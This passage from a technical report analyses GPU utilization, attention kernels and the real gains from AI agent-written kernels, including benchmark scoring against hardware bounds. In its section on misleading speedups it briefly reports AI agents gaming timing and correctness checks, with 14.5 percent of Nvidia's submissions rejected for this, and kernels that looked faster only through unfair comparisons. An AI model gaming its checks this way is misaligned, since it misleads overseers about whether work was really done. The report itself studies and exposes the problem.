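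In all four systems with figures for both prefill and decode, prefill used two to three times as much of the chip's peak arithmetic rate as decode. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* cites DeepSeek's profiling runs on H800s, where the ratio was 3.4. Erdil's model predicts a ratio of 3 to 5 for short contexts at practical speeds.

Decode speed depends little on a chip's peak arithmetic throughput. In DeepSeek's service, each H20 generated 39 percent as many tokens as each H800 with only 15 percent of the peak FP8 throughput, so the H20's high utilization mostly reflects its low peak.

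DeepSeek's figures are detailed enough to estimate a bound. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a GPU generating 1,850 tokens per second was serving about 88 users, with an average context of 4,989 tokens. Reading those users' caches and the attention weights takes about 13 milliseconds per step, and reading the experts adds some time. Network transfers take longer, about 21 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. Mazurek and Schreiber's traffic formula gives 11.8 megabytes of transfers for each user's token over the whole model, or about 1 gigabyte for 88 users.

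The actual time per token was about 48 milliseconds, so the service ran at roughly 44 percent of its network bound, leaving a headroom of 2.3 times. Zhao and colleagues put the usable network speed at 40 gigabytes per second, which would reduce the headroom to 1.8 times. The 7 percent arithmetic utilization would have suggested a headroom of 14 times. The estimate is rough because it averages over changing traffic.

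Communication can take much of the time even on faster networks. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a system of 288 processor dies that generated 2,400 tokens per second per two-die chip with a DeepSeek model. Each step took about 93 milliseconds and produced nearly two tokens per user through multi-token prediction. Exchanging tokens between experts took about 36 percent of the time.

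The 2026 figures in the table come from MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports about 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300s. DeepSeek-R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia now lists 2.71 million tokens per second on the same number of chips, or 9,390 per GPU. That rate uses 14 percent of the GB300's FP8 peak but only 5 percent of its 4-bit peak. Nvidia also lists 1.18 million tokens per second on 72 of its newer VR200 chips, which is 1.75 times as many per chip.

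Serving software is still improving quickly on new hardware. NVIDIA (2026) reports that throughput on the same GB300 system rose by a factor of up to 2.7 in six months on a version of the MLPerf test with limits on response time.

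## How close do the fastest kernels come to the hardware limit?

For a few operations, engineers have almost reached the limit. The fastest attention kernel on Nvidia's B200 has about 4 percent left to gain at a given clock speed. Across a broader collection of operations from current AI models, the top-ranked kernels take roughly 2.5 to 4 times as long as a perfect kernel would. Much of the difference arises because experts spend months tuning attention for each new chip, while most other operations get far less work.

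### How FlashAttention avoids the score matrix

The model gives each token a query, typically a list of 128 numbers, to look up information from other tokens. It multiplies the query by each of the other tokens' keys to get one score per key. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. The model uses these weights to average the tokens' values. It does this separately in many attention heads.

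The attention scores for a text of N tokens form an N×N matrix. With 32,768 tokens, one head has 1.07 billion scores, which take up 2.1 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A simple program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads those back. On a B200, moving this data takes at least 1.07 milliseconds, while the multiplications take 0.24 milliseconds at peak speed, so the program can't exceed 23 percent of peak.

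FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never writes the matrix to main memory. It splits the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit on the chip and finishes the calculation for each tile before moving to the next. Main memory then holds only the inputs and the output, about 34 megabytes per head in this example.

The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until it has seen every key. FlashAttention therefore keeps running totals for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). Subtracting the largest score before taking exponentials prevents them from overflowing. When a new tile raises the maximum from m to m′, the kernel rescales the old totals and adds the new terms, where s is a score and v the matching value:

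ℓ ← e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

o ← e^(m − m′) × o + Σ e^(s − m′) × v

After the last tile, o ÷ ℓ equals the simple program's answer, apart from rounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that this method made attention two to three times as fast as the standard PyTorch version.

### From FlashAttention-2 to Blackwell

*FlashAttention-2* (2023) divides the work better among the GPU's processing blocks than the first version did. It reports up to 230 TFLOP/s on an A100, 73 percent of peak, and speeds 1.7 to 3.0 times those of the first version, which therefore probably reached between 25 and 43 percent of peak. According to the AI software company Modular, FlashAttention-3 overlapped the softmax with the matrix multiplications on the H100 and reached 740 TFLOP/s, or 75 percent of peak.

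On the B200, exponentials became as much of a bottleneck as matrix multiplications. For every attention score, the chip does 512 FLOPs of matrix multiplication and one exponential. In each clock cycle, each processing block can do 8,192 FLOPs in its tensor cores but only 16 exponentials, so both take equally long. A kernel that did them one after the other could use at most half of the chip's peak. The H100 computes exponentials at the same rate per cycle, but its tensor cores are half as fast, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications.

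*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for the B200 that alternates between two groups of queries, so that the tensor cores multiply matrices for one group while other units compute the softmax for the other. The kernel also computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation, which needs only multiplications and additions, and it skips the softmax's rescaling step when the running maximum has barely changed. It reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71 percent of peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN 9.13 library. Nvidia has since built many of these techniques into cuDNN, and newer versions are about as fast as the FlashAttention-4 kernel.

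Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report a still higher 1,787 TFLOP/s, the current record, from a kernel developed mainly at Meta. The kernel subtracts a number fixed in advance from the scores instead of their running maximum, so it never has to rescale anything. The softmax weights stay the same because the subtracted constant cancels out in the division. The method works only if the scores stay within a certain range of the fixed number. The kernel also uses a less accurate approximation of the exponential that takes less computation.

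| Attention kernel | Year | Chip | Best TFLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Nvidia's agent-written kernel | 2026 | B200 | 1,668 | 74% |
| Meta's fixed-constant kernel | 2026 | B200 | 1,787 | 79% |

FlashAttention-4 runs seven times as fast as FlashAttention-2 but reaches almost the same share of its chip's peak. Each new chip had a different bottleneck, so engineers had to redesign the kernel to regain that share.

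These kernels are closer to the limit than the percentages suggest. FlashAttention-3's 740 TFLOP/s is 93 percent of the fastest multiplication that Bekman found on an H100. Meta's kernel is faster than any 16-bit multiplication measured on the B300, which has the same 16-bit peak. Those measurements therefore probably understate what Blackwell chips can do in short tests.

In a profile of Meta's kernel, the tensor cores were active in 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle cycles would speed it up by only 3.7 percent. If the tensor cores were equally busy in the record run, the clock must have averaged about 1,520 megahertz, compared with the 1,850 megahertz assumed in the advertised peak. Nearly all of the 21 percent shortfall from that peak would then come from the lower clock speed.

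Part of this speed came from giving up some precision. The largest relative error in one set of gradients rose from 0.24 percent with FlashAttention-4 to 1.5 percent. The gain also applies mainly to full attention, in which every token attends to every other. Full attention ran 13 percent faster in the forward pass, but causal attention, the kind that language models use, ran 1.5 percent slower. The averages that Stashuk and colleagues report imply that even the gain for full attention disappeared on the GB300, which has twice the B200's exponential throughput.

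Other forms of attention are further from peak. In the same tests, causal attention with FlashAttention-4 reached 67 percent of peak on sequences of 32,768 tokens but 32 percent on sequences of 1,024, where each tile has too little work to hide the time spent on softmax. The best backward pass reached 65 percent.

Kernels reach a much smaller share of peak throughput in 4-bit arithmetic. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports at most 3,159 TFLOP/s on a B300, little more than a fifth of the chip's 4-bit peak. The B300's tensor cores are 1.5 times as fast as the GB200's in this format, but the B300 ran attention slightly slower on sequences of 32,768 tokens, at 2,945 TFLOP/s against 2,998. Steps other than matrix multiplication limited the kernel's speed, so the faster tensor cores did not raise throughput.

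### What agents added to expert kernels

In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) assigned a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to improve attention on the B200. The agent had hardware manuals, FlashAttention-4's source code and a program that tested each attempt for correctness and speed. It worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions.

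The final kernel beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5 percent and cuDNN by up to 3.5 percent. The gain over cuDNN is the better measure of progress, because cuDNN was the stronger competitor on causal attention. Gains over cuDNN ranged from 0.4 to 3.5 percent on causal attention. On full attention, they were about 2 percent for long texts and within measurement noise for short ones.

Progress came in jumps separated by plateaus. The largest of the three changes that Chen and colleagues analyze in detail made full attention 8.1 percent faster. The kernel had been checking whether each rescaling was necessary, and the change made it always rescale, multiplying by one when nothing had changed. This added a little arithmetic but let the chip's threads run without waiting for one another. Another change gave a 2.1 percent speedup by moving a few registers, the chip's fastest storage, from threads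 with some to spare to threads that were running out.

A plateau in such a search doesn't prove that a kernel has reached the hardware limit. Six months later, Meta's kernel was 7 percent faster than the agent's best. But that gain reflects an easier problem as well as a better solution, because Meta's kernel approximates the exponentials more crudely.

The same agent achieved much larger speedups on operations that experts had tuned less. It made a mixture-of-experts kernel 1.6 times as fast as the reference version, and a kernel for a newer type of attention called Gated DeltaNet up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library's version. On a heavily tuned Nvidia kernel for predicting protein structures, it cut running time by only about 5 percent. An agent's speedup therefore depends at least as much on how well the old kernel was tuned as on the agent's ability.

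### Scoring kernels against the bound

SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues at Nvidia, scores kernels against the speed-of-light bound. Its 235 problems come from 124 models that generate or process text, images, sound and video. They consist of 94 single operations, 82 blocks that combine several operations, 33 problems in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, and 26 standard operations from text-generation software. About a third of the problems involve attention. Most problems have 16 workloads, or versions with different input sizes.

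A program called SOLAR calculates the speed-of-light bound for each workload. It traces the PyTorch code to find every operation and the size of its inputs, then rewrites each operation as a formula over indices and uses the formula to count FLOPs and bytes. Finally, it applies the roofline model to the whole problem, counting only the memory traffic that would remain if one kernel did everything. For example, one problem multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving the required data, about 126 megabytes, would take 0.016 milliseconds, and the arithmetic would take 0.06 milliseconds, so the bound is the longer time, 0.06 milliseconds.

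If a kernel takes time T, the bound is T₀ and a baseline program takes T₁, the score is

(T₁ − T₀) ÷ ((T − T₀) + (T₁ − T₀))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 10, a kernel that takes 28 microseconds scores 0.83. It has removed 80 percent of the avoidable time but still takes 2.8 times as long as the bound.

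Nvidia tested the benchmark with its own agents, which could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Measured against the original PyTorch code, their median score was 0.732, which means the median solution removed about 63 percent of the avoidable time. Nvidia then made the faster solutions the baseline for later entries, so high scores are harder to reach on the public leaderboard and are not comparable with the 0.732.

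### Why large speedups can mean little

In the same test, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch was a poor predictor of its remaining headroom. Across all workloads, the correlation between speedup and distance from the bound was only 0.10. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed.

One can't work out a kernel's remaining headroom from its speedup over PyTorch without also knowing how far PyTorch is from the bound. If PyTorch takes r times as long as the bound and a new kernel is s times as fast as PyTorch, the remaining headroom is r ÷ s. Suppose PyTorch takes 100 microseconds on each of two problems, whose bounds are 30 and 2 microseconds. A kernel that is three times as fast has a headroom of about 1.1 on the first problem and about 17 on the second.

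Many well-known results report only the speedup. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of AI-written kernels, compares them with PyTorch running operations one at a time. Some of its problems come from older models such as BERT, and a kernel can often beat that baseline by merging a few operations, without using any of the newer hardware features.

Reported speedups can also be wrong. In its own test, Nvidia rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for gaming the timing or correctness checks. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter re-test of KernelBench in which the best model's result fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

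Even an accurately measured speedup depends on the baseline. Qu and colleagues at Amazon compared one set of kernels with two baselines. The kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's automatic compiler, but only about 4.5 times as fast as Nvidia's optimized baseline. The compiler's code took about 2.1 times as long as Nvidia's baseline, and most of the remaining difference between the two speedups arose because Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than those in Nvidia's test machines.

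### The remaining factor

On November 11, 2026, Amazon's CompoundingKernel system held first place on all three leaderboards it had entered. It runs Claude Opus 5.5 in two roles. A controller reads an archive of every correct kernel found for a problem, picks one to build on and suggests a change. Other agents write the new kernel, compile it and time it on a B200. More than a thousand agents worked at once, starting from the PyTorch definitions without reference kernels or access to official scores.

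| Problem set | Problems | Mean score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | 2.5 |
| Combined operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | 2.8 |
| 8-bit and 4-bit | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | 4.1 |

The last column is the speedup of a perfect kernel divided by the speedup achieved. It averages about 2.8 across all 209 problems. The 8-bit and 4-bit problems have both the highest score and the largest remaining factor because their baseline was very slow. Cutting runtime from 38 times the bound to about 4 times removes more than 90 percent of the avoidable time, but a perfect kernel would still be about 4 times faster.

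The mean scores give a second estimate. Rearranging the formula, a kernel with score S takes

1 + (r − 1) × (1/S − 1)

times as long as the bound, where r is now the baseline's time divided by the bound. This gives 2.9, 3.0 and 4.7 for the three sets. The two estimates disagree because both apply a formula for one kernel to averages over many. The achieved speedups are geometric means and the scores are arithmetic means, while the figures for a perfect kernel are rounded. "Roughly 2.5 to 4, perhaps somewhat more" is about as precise as the published averages allow.

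Speedups also varied widely around the average. Most of Amazon's kernels were between 2 and 10 times as fast as the baseline, and 39 were at least 10 times as fast. But 21 had speedups below 1.5 times, and two were slower.

A low score doesn't always mean there is much headroom. Plain matrix multiplications and similar layers had the lowest mean score of any group, 0.766, and Qu and colleagues describe them as furthest from the bound. But the score measures the share of avoidable time removed, and PyTorch already uses Nvidia's tuned library for multiplications. If the baseline takes 1.3 times as long as the bound and a new kernel takes 1.1 times as long, the kernel scores only 0.75, even though it could become at most 10 percent faster.

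### Diminishing returns

Most of Amazon's improvement came early. The first 2 percent of the kernels that the agents tested produced 81 percent of the total gain in score, measured from the first correct kernel for each problem, and the first 15 percent produced 93 percent. The first 15 percent of the running time produced between 73 and 85 percent of the gain, depending on the set of problems.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how quickly the returns diminished, because the score flattens out as kernels get faster. If the baseline takes ten times as long as the bound, cutting the runtime to three times the bound raises the score from 0.50 to 0.82. Cutting it further, to twice the bound, makes the kernel 1.5 times as fast but adds only 0.08.

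Some of the late gains were substantial. On one 4-bit layer, the best kernel was about 14 times as fast as the baseline after 3 percent of the run, 25 times as fast after a third, and 27 times as fast near the end. On a backward pass from a vision model, the speedup was 5.7x after 5 percent of the run and eventually reached 15.2x. Other teams also briefly overtook Amazon on each of the three leaderboards.

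For about a third of the 235 problems, the final kernel descends from one that was more than 10 percent slower than the best at the time, which a search that kept only its fastest kernel would have discarded. In the 4-bit example, the controller ordered a complete rewrite of the attention step when the best kernel on that line of development ran at 9.7 times the baseline speed. The first attempt ran at only 1.5 times. The next agent found that the kernel was running out of registers and brought it back to 7.1 times. Another agent then combined the new attention step with the best existing kernel and reached 14.0 times.

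Adding agents doesn't necessarily speed up the search. Early in the run, each GPU had several jobs waiting, yet the GPUs were only about 13 percent busy because agents reserved them while compiling code. Moving compilation outside the reserved time, along with a few other fixes, raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold on the same machines. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limited the speed of the search, though they didn't test this by varying the number of agents.

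### Can any kernel reach the bound?

Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Lin and colleagues warn that power and heat limits can keep a chip from reaching the bound. To reduce that problem, the benchmark fixes the B200's clock at 1,500 megahertz and calculates the bounds for that speed. Meta's attention kernel appears to have run at about 1,500 megahertz with its tensor cores almost always busy, so power is probably not a serious obstacle in short 16-bit tests on a 1,000-watt B200.

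On B200s limited to 750 watts, both FlashAttention-4 and an earlier version of Meta's kernel ran about a third slower on average than at 1,000 watts, though the two tests also differed in batch size and timing method. Long runs also heat the chip, so a kernel in continuous use may have less headroom than it does in the benchmark.

A bigger weakness is that the bound counts only FLOPs and main-memory traffic. On the B200, the exponentials in attention's forward pass take as long as the multiplications, and in the backward pass, traffic within the chip can take longer than the arithmetic. Zadouri and colleagues redesigned the backward kernel to share data between processing blocks. They calculated that in the older design this traffic needed about 30 percent more cycles than the multiplications, so even a perfect kernel of that design would have missed the arithmetic bound by that much. Such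 limits may explain some of attention's shortfall, which makes up about a third of the total in Amazon's scores.

The delays at the start and end of each kernel cause a similar problem for small workloads. If the bound is 2 microseconds and these delays add 4, the best possible kernel takes three times as long as the bound. This would affect the 8-bit and 4-bit problems most, since narrower numbers shorten the bound but not the delays. It could partly explain why their remaining factor is larger, although Amazon's published results don't separate small workloads from large ones.

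In some cases the bound is too pessimistic. SOLAR uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, and it takes the arithmetic in the PyTorch code as given. A kernel that skips some of that arithmetic, for instance because many inputs are zero, could in principle beat the bound.

### From benchmark problems to real workloads

The benchmark's average gives every problem equal weight, regardless of how much of a model's running time the operation takes, so an average speedup of 2.8 doesn't mean a whole model would run 2.8 times faster. Amazon's kernels were also measured against PyTorch programs, while companies that serve models already use tuned kernels for the operations that take the most time. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the gain in a real serving system to be smaller than the speedups of individual kernels.

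A kernel that is fast on the benchmark's input sizes may be slow on others. Many of Amazon's kernels contain separate code for different sizes. For a state-space scan, which some models use in place of attention, the agents kept a chain of several kernels for most sizes and switched to a single fused kernel where that was faster. The median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, partly because large files contain code for several sizes.

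Amazon tested its submitted kernels for correctness on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme input values, and found faults. For example, the fastest early kernel for the vision model's backward pass gave correct answers on every official workload but failed on some other sizes. Fixing it cut its speedup from 5.7x to 4.3x, and the search took another 3 percent of the run to make up the loss. The tests did not measure the kernels' speed on these additional sizes and values.

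Specialization matters less if agents can adapt a kernel quickly. Nvidia's agent took about 30 minutes to convert its attention kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. The converted kernel beat cuDNN by up to 7.0 percent, a larger margin than the original achieved after seven days of work.

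## How much does a faster kernel speed up the whole system?

A faster kernel usually speeds up the whole system by much less than its own gain, because the system also spends time on other work. In the best-documented case, an AI system made one of Google's matrix multiplication kernels 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent. Larger gains come from improving many parts at once or from starting with poorly tuned software.

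### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967. Suppose a kernel takes a fraction f of a program's running time and becomes s times as fast. It then needs only f/s of the original time, while everything else takes as long as before. The fraction of the running time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

and the whole program becomes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. If a kernel takes 20 percent of the time, doubling its speed saves 10 percent and makes the program 1.11 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast saves 18 percent. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save only 20 percent, a speedup of 1.25.

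The law also works in reverse. If we know how much faster the kernel and the whole system became, we can calculate what share of the original runtime the kernel took, and therefore how much time a perfect kernel could have saved.

### One kernel in Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score each new version. The best versions become starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used the agent on a matrix multiplication kernel for TPUs. The agent rewrote the rule that picks a tile size for each matrix shape, without changing the kernel's arithmetic. The researchers collected shapes from the kernel's users, tuned the rule on half and tested it on the other half.

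The paper reports an "average 23% kernel speedup across all kernels" compared with a rule written by experts, and a 1 percent reduction in Gemini's training time. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, it needed 18.7 percent less time, so it must have taken about 5.3 percent of training time. If "23%" instead means time saved, the share was 4.3 percent. The word "speedup" favors the first reading, as does Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which says the agent "sped up" the kernel by 23 percent.

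On either reading, removing the kernel would have saved only about 5 percent. This estimate is rough because the 1 percent saving is rounded. A true saving between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would put the kernel's share between about 3 and 8 percent. The 23 percent may also be an unweighted average over shapes, some of which take up much more training time than others.

Matrix multiplication takes roughly half or more of the time in the training runs with published breakdowns, so the tuned kernel, with a 5 percent share, was probably one of several that Gemini uses. If all the multiplications took 60 percent of the time and sped up as much as this kernel did, training time would fall by 11 percent.

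A 1 percent saving can still be worthwhile. Meta's training budget for Llama 3 405B was about 26 million GPU-hours at the speed the training run achieved. One percent of that is 260,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about half a million dollars at $2 per GPU-hour. The agent also took only days to do work that had taken engineers months.

### Google's other results

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32 percent ("up to" 32.5 percent in the announcement) for one configuration of one model that Google runs on GPUs. The agent edited code that a compiler had already optimized, and it made the steps that prepare the kernel's inputs and process its outputs 15 percent faster. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the whole model, but if attention took 20 percent of the model's running time, the faster kernel would save about 5 percent of the total. The large gain suggests that the compiler's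 version was much slower than the best hand-tuned attention kernels, on which a later Nvidia agent gained only a few percent.

Another result concerns scheduling. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory may have processor cores left that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each suitable machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the number of cores the job needs divided by the number free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 40 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would use half its free memory but only a tenth of its free cores. Putting the job there would leave 36 cores and 16 gigabytes free, which is enough memory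 for only one more such job.

Novikov and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulator. After Google deployed it across its data centers, measurements confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. That figure is already system-wide, so Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it further. But the rule balances processor cores and memory, so it probably does little for accelerator utilization.

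Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review published a year later, adds no new figure for Gemini's training time. It reports that engineers now regularly use the agent in designing TPUs. In two days, the agent helped find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20 percent.

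The review's largest speedups come from other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up training and inference about fourfold for models that simulate molecules. These companies' code had presumably received less tuning than Gemini's.

### OpenAI's serving software

OpenAI reports bigger system-wide gains than Google, from work on the software that serves its models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes how the earlier software split each request into a fixed number of chunks to spread it over a chip's processing blocks. With eight chunks per request, for example, each chunk would have 12,500 tokens in a 100,000-token conversation but only 125 in a 1,000-token one, so blocks with small chunks could finish early and wait. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, analyzed several weeks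 of traffic and wrote rules that adapt the split, which made token generation more than 20 percent faster.

Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had rewritten OpenAI's production kernels. The rewrite and the model's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20 percent. If cost is proportional to chip time, the same chips can now do 1.25 times as much work. OpenAI doesn't publish the speedups of individual kernels, but Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the average. The kernels became 1.25 times as fast if they accounted for all of the serving cost, and 1.5 times as fast if they accounted for 60 percent of it.

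GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model used for speculative decoding, which raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of about 1.4, but the combined gain is probably lower because a better draft model doesn't speed up prefill.

Part of the difference between OpenAI's 20 percent and Google's 1 percent is that OpenAI's figure covers work on many kernels, while Google's covers one. OpenAI also gives few details of its baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how well tuned the old kernels were.

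### How small gains add up

When parts of a program run one after another, the time saved in each part adds up. The clearest published breakdown is in *Agentic kernels in production*, by Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers. Baseten reports that its agents sped up two image generators on Nvidia's B300. They cut the time for each step of Qwen-Image in 8-bit arithmetic by 42.3 percent, from 245.6 to 141.8 milliseconds.

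| Change to Qwen-Image | Share of original time saved |
|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values in one multiplication, and fusing the steps that follow | 15.8% |
| Speeding up individual kernels | 7.6% |
| Preparing the scale factors of 8-bit numbers in advance | 7.3% |
| Folding separate additions into neighboring kernels | 5.2% |
| Fusing normalization with the conversion to 8 bits | 4.3% |
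| Reusing results that the model had computed twice | 2.1% |
| Total | 42.3% |

The largest of the six changes would have made the model 1.19 times as fast on its own, and all six together made it 1.73 times as fast. Most of the saving came from removing or merging work. Replacing kernels with faster ones that do the same job accounted for only 7.6 of the 42.3 percentage points saved.

The same time saving gives a larger speedup when a step is already shorter. Baseten tuned individual kernels after the other changes, when a step took about 160 milliseconds. The tuning saved about 19 milliseconds, which made each step 1.13 times as fast. At the start, the same saving would have made each step 1.08 times as fast.

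One row looks doubtful under Amdahl's law, however. The kernels that Baseten lists became only 1.13 to 1.22 times as fast. For those speedups to save 19 milliseconds, the kernels would have had to take at least 104 of the remaining 160 milliseconds, which seems a lot for kernels that mostly rescale numbers and convert them between formats. Some of the saving probably came from kernels not on the list or from shorter gaps between kernels.

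The same agents cut the time for FLUX.2, the other image generator, by 15.2 percent. On language models, including MiniMax M3, they raised output by at most 5.5 percent. Baseten says the gain was smaller because language-model kernels are already mature, which leaves less to improve.

### New chips, unusual shapes and neglected code

MiniMax M3 itself gained far more on a less familiar chip. According to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), teams at AMD and the company Embedded LLM raised its output on AMD's MI355X from 109 tokens per second per GPU, in the first version that worked on the chip, to 342, a factor of 3.1. The bottleneck kept moving as they worked, as Amdahl's law predicts. If a kernel that accounts for half the total running time becomes five times as fast, it then accounts for only a sixth of the new total, so further work on it gains little.

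SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports both a small and a large throughput gain for one model on one chip. A new kernel for choosing experts ran 1.31 to 6.29 times as fast as the old one, depending on the number of tokens, but raised total throughput by only 1.9 percent. The old kernel must therefore have taken between 2 and 8 percent of the total running time. Over three months, all the software changes together raised throughput to as much as 19 times its original level. That would take about 156 gains of 1.9 percent each, so some of the other changes must have had a much larger effect.

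Early versions can be extremely slow. SemiAnalysis reports that the throughput of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the MI355X rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU in 26 days. This gain came from 31 changes, which compounded at an average of about 16 percent each. They included a switch to 4-bit weights, so part of the gain came from lower numerical precision.

Together AI, another company that serves models, launched its Together Compiler in November 2026. The compiler uses agents to rewrite a model's kernels. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on the MI355X. The figure comes from Together AI's own tests, and Cross doesn't give the baseline. Three- and nineteenfold gains over early software are possible on this chip, so the 3.7-fold gain may reflect a slow baseline as much as good kernels.

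Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* uses a stronger baseline. It compares the agents' kernels on Nvidia's B200 with the company's own hand-written megakernel, a single kernel that runs the entire model. Llama 3.2 1B went from 1,649 to 2,118 tokens per second, a gain of 28 percent for the whole model. If the test served one user with 16-bit weights, the chip had to read about 2.5 gigabytes per token, and its memory bandwidth would allow about 3,200 tokens per second. The agents' version reached roughly 65 percent of that limit, up from 51 percent, which leaves room for a further speedup of at most about 1.5 times.

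Kernels for unusual shapes can be improved even on a familiar chip. A general kernel has to handle any number of requests, while a specialized one can be written for exactly four, for example. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin describe how agents at the data company Databricks wrote such kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B on the B200. The new kernels were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in the serving program vLLM.

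Li and colleagues do not report a speedup for the whole model, and the effect could be small. In their worked example, one kernel's time fell from 25 to 18 microseconds. If a model ran that kernel 36 times per token and took 10 milliseconds per token, the faster kernel would save 2.5 percent of the time per token.

They also caught kernels that looked faster only because the comparison was unfair. In one case, the test replayed the new kernel's launches as a single recorded sequence but launched each step of the old version separately. Serving software often records its launches anyway, so such a gain could disappear in production.

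### Meta's kernels for three kinds of chip

Code often stays slow because there is too much of it for experts to tune. Meta ranks advertisements with more than 1,500 models, which run on Nvidia, AMD and Meta's own MTIA chips. The models use more than 200 operations just to prepare their input data. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one kind of chip. At that rate, one expert would need 23 to 92 years to cover 200 operations on three kinds of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

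Meta's KernelEvolve agents cut kernel development time from weeks to hours. Their kernels run up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions, but that speedup is for individual operations, not a whole model.

A missing kernel can slow a system in a way that Amdahl's law doesn't capture. If an accelerator has no kernel for one data preparation step, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate CPU servers. When requests to one MTIA model went through such servers, the slowest 1 percent took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with at least 61 milliseconds when the requesting computer prepared the data itself and contacted the accelerators directly. The extra network trip accounts for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Adding the missing kernel can therefore remove a whole stage from the system, even if the step involves little arithmetic and the kernel is not especially fast.

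Meta also reports a result for complete training runs. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) moved recommendation models from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X and raised training throughput by up to 1.5 times over a direct port. Agents wrote some of the kernels, but the team also changed the models to use the AMD chip's larger memory and developed a better method of choosing kernels, so the agents' share of the gain is unknown.

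The table puts these results in order of their effect on the whole system. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Source and system | Baseline | Gain of the part | Gain of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues, Gemini training | Experts' tile-size rule | 1.23× | 1% less time |
| Baseten, language models | Existing kernels in vLLM | – | Up to 5.5% more tokens/s |
| OpenAI, division of requests | Fixed number of chunks | – | Over 20% faster generation |
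| OpenAI, production kernels | Earlier kernels | – | 20% lower cost |
| Together AI, Llama 3.2 1B on B200 | Hand-written megakernel | – | 1.28× |
| Zhang and colleagues, training on AMD | Direct port from Nvidia | – | Up to 1.5× |
| Baseten, Qwen-Image | Existing version in SGLang | 1.13–1.22× | 1.73× |
| Cross, Together Compiler on MI355X | Not stated | – | Up to 3.7× |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 122B | Best kernels in vLLM | 1.8–5.2× | – |
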